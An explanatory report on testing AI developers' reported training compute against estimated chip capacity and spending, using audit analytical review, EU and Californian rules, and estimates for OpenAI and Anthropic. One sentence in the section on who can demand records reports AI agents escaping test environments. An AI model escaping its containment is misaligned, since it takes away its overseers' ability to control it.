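# Checking reported AI training compute against a developer's total computing capacity and spending

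## How auditors test a figure without checking every record

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union, California and some other jurisdictions impose duties on developers of models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. Developers count this compute themselves, on their own machines, and outsiders see at most one total per model. A developer that undercounts a model's compute or leaves a model out may escape duties it owes, and readers cannot detect this from the total alone.

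A large company records millions of sales a year, too many for financial auditors to check individually. One of their tests is therefore analytical review, in which they use other data to predict what a reported figure should be, then compare the reported figure with this prediction, called the expectation. The same method can be applied to AI because a developer owns or rents a limited number of chips, and every hour of chip time is either used for something or left idle. If the chips could have done far more work than the reported models and the company's ordinary business account for, the report may be incomplete.

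### Predicting a hotel's room revenue

An auditor can test a hotel's reported room revenue without opening any guest's bill. A hotel with 100 rooms can sell 36,500 room-nights a year. If guests filled 70 percent of them at an average price of $120, room revenue should be about $3.07 million (36,500 × 0.70 × $120). If the accounts show $2.5 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the difference of about $570,000. A floor may have closed for repairs, travel agents may have received steep discounts, or a night clerk may have taken cash from some guests without recording their stays.

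The source of the 70 percent occupancy rate matters more than the arithmetic. If it comes from the booking system that also produces the revenue figure, any cash guests the clerk left out are missing from both, and the two numbers still agree. An outside laundry that bills the hotel for each set of sheets gives the auditor a number the clerk had no part in producing.

*International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 520* (External Reporting Board, 2011) explains that an auditor can predict an apartment building's rental income from the rents, the number of apartments and the vacancy rate. If the auditor has verified those inputs, the prediction can be persuasive enough to replace further checks of individual records. Comparing profit margins gives weaker support for a revenue figure and works better alongside other tests.

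### The two standards and their revisions

The New Zealand text conforms to International Standard on Auditing 520 (ISA 520), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national bodies issue in their own editions. In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2305*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both standards are old, and attempts to replace them have had different results.

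The latest UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 520* (2025), is dated September 25, 2025, but FRC (2025) described that day's changes across its standards as conforming amendments, which follow from revisions elsewhere in the set. IAASB (2026) proposed a larger revision in August 2026, when it put a new ISA 520 out for comment together with new versions of its standards on audit evidence and responses to risk. Comments close on December 15, 2026, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and IAASB (2026) aims in its work plan to finish in the last quarter of 2027. The Australian standard-setter expects the new rules to cover financial periods that begin about 18 months after approval, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). On that schedule, the change would take effect around the middle of 2029.

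The American standard, AS 2305, began as a text of the accountants' professional body, which the PCAOB adopted as an interim measure in 2003. When the board proposed a replacement in June 2024, it acknowledged that the standard had not changed significantly since 1989 (PCAOB, 2024). That proposal now looks abandoned. The board's new leaders dropped nearly all of their predecessors' pending rule projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026), and the replacement is not on the agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Interim standards that the board has not replaced stay in effect, so AS 2305 still binds auditors in its old form.

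### Four steps before the comparison

ISA 520 requires four things of an auditor who wants to rely on analytical review as evidence. AS 2305 has much the same requirements in a looser order.

An auditor first decides whether the test suits the claim. Analytical review works best on large volumes of transactions that are predictable over time. It also helps check that nothing is missing from the records, which sampling does badly because an unrecorded sale may have left no invoice to find. The PCAOB makes the same point about omissions, and adds that comparing total salaries with headcount may expose unauthorised payments that look fine individually. An unreported training run is an omission like an unrecorded sale. But training compute is less predictable. The PCAOB warns that relationships between figures hold less well in an unstable environment, or where management can choose what to spend,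 as with maintenance and advertising. Both conditions apply to AI developers, which work in an unstable industry and can shift capacity between research and customers whenever they like.

Under both standards, data is generally more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company. Internal data is more reliable when it comes from people who are not responsible for the figure being tested, when the system that produced it has adequate controls, and when it has already been audited. ISA 520 also has the auditor consider whether a budget is a result that management expects or a goal it would like to reach. This distinction matters for AI because data centre announcements often describe goals, and a reviewer who counts announced chips as installed will overstate capacity. The American rule is stricter on one point. Before using the results, the auditor should test the controls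 over the financial information that went into them, or do other work to support its completeness and accuracy. ISA 520 requires the auditor to consider controls when evaluating reliability, but lets the auditor decide whether to test those controls.

Once the auditor has suitable data, they form an expectation of the figure. It can draw on earlier periods, budgets, industry ratios or physical quantities such as floor space, and it must be precise enough to show an error that matters. Monthly figures usually reveal more errors than annual ones, and figures for each location more than a company-wide total, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a broad total. Some quantities are hard to predict at any level of detail. The XRB text gives research and advertising spending as examples of costs that vary more from period to period than profit margins do. Amounts that build up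 over a period tend to be easier to predict than balances at a single date. This is a reason to measure compute by the hours that chips were available during the year, since a count of chips on December 31 would be misleading if the stock doubled in the autumn.

Under the abandoned American proposal, according to PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, auditors could not have based their expectation of a figure on the company's own amount or on information derived from it, a practice the board called circular auditing. The rule is still worth applying to AI, because much of what outsiders know about a developer's computing comes from the developer.

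The remaining step is to set the threshold, which is the largest difference the auditor will accept without investigating. The auditor should set it during planning, before making the comparison, because an auditor who has already seen the gap can easily justify a threshold just above it. Its size depends mainly on materiality, which is roughly the size of error that could sway someone relying on the accounts. The threshold should be lower when the risk of error is higher, and it has to allow for several small errors adding up to a large one. If the hotel's auditor had set a threshold of $150,000, the gap of $570,000 would be nearly four times that amount.

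There is disagreement over whether the standards should cap the threshold. According to AUASB, the draft ISA 520 would cap it at performance materiality, which is set below materiality to leave room for errors the auditor has missed. The PCAOB's 2024 proposal had a similar cap. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, asked the board to remove it.

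If a difference exceeds the threshold, the auditor must investigate it. Under both standards, the auditor must ask management for an explanation and then find evidence that supports it, because management's word is ordinarily not enough.

### Directing attention and supplying evidence

Auditing standards are far less demanding when auditors use analytical review to plan their work than when they use it to test a figure. Early in an audit, the auditor compares this year's figures with last year's, or the company's with its competitors', and plans more work wherever they look odd. Separate standards cover this use (ISA 315 internationally, AS 2110 in the United States), and the four steps of ISA 520 do not apply to it. A rough expectation is enough at this stage, because a surprising figure only leads to a closer look.

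Auditors return to analytical review near the end of the audit to check whether the accounts as a whole fit what they have learned about the company. ISA 520 requires this, and AS 2810 covers it in the United States. If auditors find a new risk at that stage, they have to revise the risk assessment and change the remaining work.

Auditors can also use analytical review as evidence that a figure is right, in place of some or all of the checks on individual records. They call this a substantive analytical procedure, and all four steps apply to it. When it is the main test of a significant claim, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to document the expectation and the factors behind it, the result of the comparison, and any follow-up work on significant differences. For significant risks, the PCAOB considers analytical review alone unlikely to be enough. The international rules require some checks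 of individual records in such cases unless the auditor also tests the company's controls, and the AUASB paper shows that the draft revision keeps this requirement. The draft would also recognise that a comparison too imprecise to count as a substantive procedure can still add to the evidence from other tests.

Managers who can override controls can adjust several figures at once so that the relationships between them look normal. For this reason, the PCAOB considers substantive analytical procedures alone poorly suited to detecting fraud.

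An outsider's check on training compute is of the attention-directing kind. The outsider works from public data and cannot test the developer's controls. The worry is also often that a developer has left out a run on purpose, and auditors trust the method least when an omission may be deliberate. A large gap can still give a regulator grounds to ask for records. A regulator or appointed auditor with access to the developer's machine logs could come much closer to meeting the four steps, and for them the absence of a gap would be some evidence that the report is complete.

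### Measuring what chips do

Applying the method to AI requires a few terms. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Developers and lawmakers state training compute in FLOP, and they write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large (10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). An accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, though in practice a chip does useful work at only part of its rated speed.

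An accelerator-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. It is the natural unit for capacity because an accelerator-hour used for one job cannot be used for another.

Developers use accelerators for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. It usually has a long first stage on a large body of text and other data (pre-training) and a later stage that shapes the model's behaviour and skills (post-training). The final training run includes both stages for the model that is released. Developers also use a large amount of experiment compute, which covers test runs, failed runs, generating synthetic data, and training models they never release. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question or to help the developer's own staff write code.

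### The balance

These pieces fit together in one equation, on which the whole check rests:

**available accelerator-hours = reported final runs + experiments + inference + lost time + capacity rented out + residual**

The left side is all the computing that the developer's own and rented chips could supply in the period. Lost time is time when chips are idle, broken or waiting between jobs. Some developers also rent out spare chips to other companies. The remainder is capacity minus the reported final runs. The residual is what is left of the remainder after subtracting the other items.

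The equation always holds, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. A reviewer can use it to test a reported figure only after estimating the other items independently of that figure. A reviewer who assumes that all the unexplained hours went to experiments will get a residual of zero whether or not the developer reported honestly.

Take an invented developer whose chips supply 100 million accelerator-hours in a year, about what 11,400 accelerators provide by running day and night. It reports two models, whose final training runs took 7 million and 3 million accelerator-hours. The reviewer estimates the rest from outside data, with a range for each item:

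| Item | Best estimate (million accelerator-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Available accelerator-hours | 100 | 90 to 110 |
| Reported final runs | 10 | as reported |
| Experiments | 40 | 30 to 50 |
| Inference | 33 | 28 to 38 |
| Lost time | 10 | 8 to 12 |
| Capacity rented out | 2 | known from a contract |
| Residual | 5 | −22 to 32 |

The extremes of the last row assume that every estimate errs in the same direction, which is unlikely, but they show roughly how uncertain the result is. If the reviewer set a threshold of 15 million accelerator-hours in advance, a residual of 5 million is well below it, and the reviewer stops there. The developer could still have trained a third model on 5 million accelerator-hours without telling anyone.

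The hotel comparison fails here because the auditor predicts all of the hotel's reported revenue, while the developer's reported runs use only a tenth of its capacity. If the occupancy estimate is off by 5 percent, the expected revenue is also off by 5 percent, but a 5 percent error in the capacity estimate equals half of the compute the developer reported.

If the same developer had 130 million accelerator-hours available, give or take 10 million, and the other estimates stayed the same, the residual would be 35 million, more than twice the threshold. Even with every estimate at the end of its range most favourable to the developer, 8 million accelerator-hours would remain unexplained. The cause could be an unreported model or a product launch that pushed inference far above the reviewer's range, and the reviewer could not tell which from the balance alone.

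## Which compute figures developers report, and to whom

A reviewer first has to choose which reported figure to test, because "training compute" can mean the single run that produced a released model, all the computing that went into that model, or the computing behind a whole family of models with a common base. Developers choose which meaning to use when they publish voluntarily, and lawmakers have written their own definitions.

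Suppose a developer pre-trains a model, then improves it with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts). After release, the developer does another round of reinforcement learning. The table shows the compute for each activity, in units of 10^25 FLOP, and how much of it counts toward each of three possible totals. SB 53 is a California law on the largest models.

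| Activity | Compute used | Final training run | EU cumulative total | SB 53 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.2 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Test runs and failed experiments | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| Evaluations and auxiliary models | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning after release | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
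| Total | 18.1 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

The developer could truthfully report 9.5 × 10^25, 10.4 × 10^25 or 11.6 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, so by this count the model came under the law only when it was trained further after release.

The other entries in the balance have to match the chosen total. The EU total already includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the balance otherwise counts as experiment compute. A reviewer who subtracts both the EU total and a full estimate for experiments therefore subtracts that compute twice, which makes the residual too small.

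### The European Union's thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed definition. They set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

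The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and its provider (roughly, the company that puts it on the EU market) must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

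A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other models.

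A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers assign chips to a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to keep tracking it afterwards. The notification gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. Providers of open-source models must also notify, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission keeps such data confidential, so an outside reviewer should not expect to see the figure.

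The Commission may change the 10^25 threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. If the Commission raises it, a developer's notified total could fall from one year to the next simply because fewer of its models qualify.

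### What counts towards the total

The definition of training compute depends on whether a model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, the Commission asks for the cumulative total, which as a rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Adding figures from the two classes would therefore combine different measures.

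The cumulative total includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. A developer that merges existing models or starts from existing parameters also adds the compute used to train them, which may have run on another company's chips.

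Developers may leave out:

- compute for generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer throws away
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers
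- repeating calculations to save memory

The distillation rule allows the largest lawful gap between a developer's reported and total compute. A developer can train a very large model, keep it inside the company and release a smaller model that imitates it, without counting the large model's training compute in the smaller model's total. The large model may still need its own notification, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. If the developer uses it only to produce the smaller model, the developer might argue that the large model never reached the market, and its training run could then appear in no report. A reviewer who finds that much unreported compute has therefore not necessarily found a breach of the rules.

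The Commission also defines a model broadly. A model starts with its large pre-training run and includes everything its provider later builds from that run. Products with different names can therefore share one EU compute total, which grows after release.

### The two methods and the error margin

Under the hardware-based method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their rated peak speed and their average utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calculates this from a rated peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent.

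The architecture-based method estimates training compute from the model's design. For some large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model reads). Another example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware estimate requires chip logs, while the architecture estimate requires the model's size and the volume of its training data. A regulator with both estimates could check one against the other, but the Commission asks for only one. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so reviewers also need to know the precision to convert FLOP into chip time.

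Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A reported 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore correspond to a true figure of 2.8 to 5.2 × 10^25. If a developer assumes 50 percent utilisation but the chips achieved 35 percent, that error alone uses up the margin, because the true figure is 30 percent lower than the reported one.

In the earlier worked balance, a 30 percent error in the reported runs would shift the residual by 3 million accelerator-hours, far less than the uncertainty about experiments alone. The error matters more near a reporting threshold, where it can determine whether a developer reports at all. A developer that honestly estimates 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 without reporting it.

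The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a model documentation form that is more useful for this check. It covers training compute, how that compute was measured, energy use, and the length of training in both calendar days and chip-days for each type of chip. Capacity can also be measured in chip-days, so the two can be compared directly. But developers report chip-days to only one significant figure, so an entry of 2 × 10^5 H100-days could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. Signatories provide these details to the authorities on request and do not have to publish them.

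### American rules, in FLOP and in dollars

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list does not mention synthetic data, so the table leaves it out of the SB 53 total. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

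SB 53 does not require developers to publish a model's total training compute. If a developer accepts that the law covers one of its models, a reviewer learns only that training the model took more than 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers have also tried setting thresholds in dollars. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. New York's RAISE Act also had a dollar threshold while it was a bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York has since amended the act, which has a start date of January 1, 2027, to follow California's approach of combining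 a count of operations with a revenue test.

SB 1047's cost figure was based on cloud prices, so it would have been hard to find in a developer's accounts. A developer training on its own chips pays for equipment, electricity and staff instead. Falling prices would also have changed which runs the threshold covered, since a run of the same size could cost more than $100 million one year and less the next. A FLOP threshold avoids both problems, but a reviewer has to convert the total before comparing it with capacity or spending.

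President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, came closest to collecting figures on both training compute and total computing capacity. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, and reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

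Officials could have compared the reported runs with the reported clusters. The comparison would have had gaps, because a developer could spread its work over smaller sites, and a cluster's rated speed does not show how many hours each developer had on it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### What developers publish

Outsiders depend mostly on voluntary disclosure, which has declined. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 for what they make public, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

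When developers publish a figure, it often covers only part of a model's development. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time for its V3 model and stated that this excluded earlier research and test runs. Its later figure of $294,000 for R1 covered the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model, but not the cost of V3. Readers who took it for the cost of building R1 from scratch were wrong by millions of dollars. DeepSeek had described what the number covered, but others repeated it without that description.

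### Who can demand the records

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to take measures such as withdrawing a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

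Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and divides them into two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Mondaq article does not list compute among the topics.

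The AI Office could still ask about it. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the compute they used for training, and the office can demand that documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate the model itself. A regulation on these evaluations took effect on August 10, 2026, and covers technical access and the appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, access under the draft could extend to source code, model parameters and hosting infrastructure.

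Access to infrastructure would be the most valuable of these for checking compute. But an evaluation concerns a particular model, and an expert examining it would not necessarily see the developer's other computing jobs, which would include any unreported run. In July 2026 the AI Office also gained inspection powers for certain AI systems, such as those built into very large online platforms, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

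By November 2026, the Commission was concentrating on safety incidents. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials were still analysing the replies to the first requests. She also said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although developers must report them.

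Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, among others. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use.

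American states are turning to outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's SB 53 does not require third-party audits, though earlier proposals did, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. California also has a separate law on AI auditors. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety policy without recounting its compute, so these audits will help verify reported compute only if their scope includes it.

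In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. What these evaluators can check also depends on their access. An evaluator who sees only the model under test knows little more about total compute than the public does, but one with access to job logs from all the developer's clusters could directly check reported training compute against total capacity.

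### Matching the figure to the capacity

Before comparing a reported figure with a capacity estimate, the reviewer should check that both cover the same work by the same companies in the same months.

1. **Definition.** Write down which activities the figure includes, how the developer estimated it and how large an error the rules allow. Move anything that belongs on another line of the balance, such as synthetic data, and remove compute that ran on someone else's chips, such as the training of another company's open model.
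2. **Shared bases.** Check whether several reported models grew out of one pre-training run. If they did, count that run once and add only the later training for each version.
3. **Legal entity.** Decide which group of companies the check covers, then include all of its models and all the chips available to it. The provider under EU law may have paid another company to do the training. In that case, the hours belong to whoever's capacity the reviewer is counting, and an estimate for a parent company needs the reported runs of its subsidiaries too.
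4. **Period.** Assign each run to the months when the chips were working, which may be well before the release date. Split runs that cross the end of the year. EU figures may also be missing for models that reached the market before August 2, 2025, because their providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.
5. **Record.** Write down every adjustment before calculating the residual, for the same reason that auditors set the threshold in advance.

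Suppose the invented developer at the start of this section reports its EU total of 11.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the reviewer is checking 2026. The developer did all the work before release in 2026 and the extra reinforcement learning in 2027. The reviewer enters 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP as the final run, counts the 1.2 × 10^25 for synthetic data under experiments, and assigns the remaining 0.9 × 10^25, for the extra reinforcement learning, to 2027.

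## Estimating a developer's total computing capacity

The reviewer compares the reported training compute with the accelerator-hours the developer had available in the same period. Developers rarely publish their available hours, but outsiders can estimate them from the chips' electricity use, the developer's spending on the chips, or the number of chips.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with two and a half times the rated speed of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), compares chips by their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100, twice the 16-bit rate in the Commission's example. Epoch AI is a research institute, and its document estimates the capacity of five large developers by a mixture of these formulas:

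- Power: H100e = power drawn by the computing equipment ÷ power needed per H100e
- Spending: H100e-hours = spending on computing ÷ price per H100e-hour
- Chip count: H100e = chips installed × H100e per chip × share running × share the developer can use

A reviewer can use spending to estimate the chip-hours available over a whole period. Power and chip counts describe a single date, so estimating chip-hours from them also requires knowing how the fleet grew between dates.

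### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips. By its own published figures, its total capacity was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) when 2023 ended, tripled to 0.6 GW over the following year and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025, though its chart marks the last figure as an estimate. Epoch AI converted 1.9 GW into chips as follows, with a 90 percent interval for each uncertain quantity.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
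|---|---|---|
| Power OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | 0 MW | −34 to 34 MW |
| Computing equipment or whole building? | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of the computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between a chip's sale and its first use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Allowance for equipment outside the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
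| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The third row matters because a data centre also uses electricity for cooling and other building systems. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW covered whole buildings, the power available to its chips was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10 percent chance. Companies usually quote the power used by computing equipment, and the whole-building reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

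The estimate also depends on which chips the electricity powers. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it needs only about 830 watts per H100 equivalent (H100e). If OpenAI had only H100s, 1,950 MW would run 1.34 million of them, and if it had only GB200s, the same power would run 2.36 million H100e. The range between these two figures covers most of the published interval.

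Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for installation time. The table includes this delay because it affects the estimated number of Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, in OpenAI's 2025 fleet. Nvidia began selling them around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means fewer of them in that fleet. The assumption is reasonable for a company that rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, but OpenAI has not published its own mix.

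The power figure comes from OpenAI, so an auditor would not count it as independent evidence. But a company that wants to impress investors has more reason to overstate its capacity than to understate it, and overstated capacity would make the residual too large, which would not help the company hide a training run.

### The same fleet estimated from spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by rental prices at the time. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e (90 percent interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), 6 percent below the estimate based on power. The interval is wide, so such close agreement is partly luck.

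For the end of 2024, the estimate based on power is 384,000 H100e (276,000 to 485,000), and the estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000). The spending estimate is about 30 percent higher, though the intervals overlap.

Most of the difference comes from converting an annual total into a rate on one date. If spending grew steadily at 2.4 times a year, OpenAI was spending about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, about 50% more than its total for that year. At that rate, 506,000 H100e would have cost about $2.30 an hour each. At the same price, 384,000 H100e would have cost only about $7.7 billion a year. OpenAI would have been spending that amount if most of 2025's growth came later in the year, and early GB200 deliveries did run months late because racks overheated.

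Price could also explain the discrepancy. If OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year on 384,000 H100e, it was paying about $3 an hour for each. One-year H100 rentals cost about that in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, so older contracts might have kept OpenAI's average high. Annual totals cannot show whether late growth or older contracts contributed more. Rounding adds a smaller error to the power estimate, since 0.6 GW could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, or 8 percent either way. The same rounding shifts the 2025 figure by less than 3 percent.

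Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI directly stated its capacity for each year-end. The 2024 disagreement still matters to a reviewer because the fleet's size at the start of 2025 affects that year's total hours.

### From two year-ends to hours

A fleet that grows by a constant percentage each month has an average size of (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start), where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 a year later. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant rate, its average size was 1,357,000 ÷ 1.51, or about 900,000 H100e. Multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in 2025 gives about 7.9 billion H100e-hours.

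At $2 an hour those hours would cost $15.8 billion, 3 percent less than the reported $16.3 billion. Other growth paths between the same dates give different totals:

| How the fleet grew during 2025 | Average (million H100e) | H100e-hours (billion) | Price implied by $16.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage each month | 0.90 | 7.9 | $2.07 |
| Same number of chips each month | 1.06 | 9.3 | $1.75 |
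| Slow start, with 600,000 in mid-year | 0.78 | 6.8 | $2.39 |
| Constant percentage, starting from 506,000 | 1.00 | 8.8 | $1.86 |

A large customer might have paid any of the four implied prices, so the spending doesn't show which path is right. It does support the view that OpenAI's gigawatts measure computing equipment rather than whole buildings. If they measured whole buildings, OpenAI would have had only about 1.05 million H100e at the end of 2025, and proportionally fewer a year earlier, and would have paid around $3.40 an hour for each. That is more than the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental even in 2023.

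The $2 price is as doubtful as the power figure. Epoch AI uses a central price of $1.95 for Anthropic in 2024, but it also cites an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that implies $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on long contracts. At $1.45, the $16.3 billion would buy 11.2 billion hours, over 40 percent more than the estimate from power. OpenAI probably paid more than the survey price on its earlier contracts, though nobody outside the company knows its average. A reviewer should therefore fix the price in advance, as with the threshold.

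The estimate of 7.9 billion hours assumes that the published year-end fleet sizes are right, that the fleet grew smoothly between them, and that every rented chip was available around the clock. It includes lost time but leaves out chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers. The total would be about 5.7 billion hours if both year-end fleets were at the low ends of their intervals, and about 9.9 billion if both were at the high ends.

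Two outside figures weakly support the estimate. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show $34 billion of total costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. That makes $16.3 billion of cloud spending credible, but the amounts aren't directly comparable because OpenAI also rents from other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for more than chips. Chip sales put a loose upper limit on OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI would have been using about 13 percent.

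### Anthropic, where power and spending disagree

Anthropic also rents nearly all its chips, but power and spending give very different estimates of its capacity relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. According to press reports, Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending was $6.8 billion, about 42 percent of OpenAI's.

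| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Capacity, end of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 68% |
| H100e-hours in 2025 | 7.9 billion | 4.9 billion | 63% |
| Cloud spending in 2025 (press) | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
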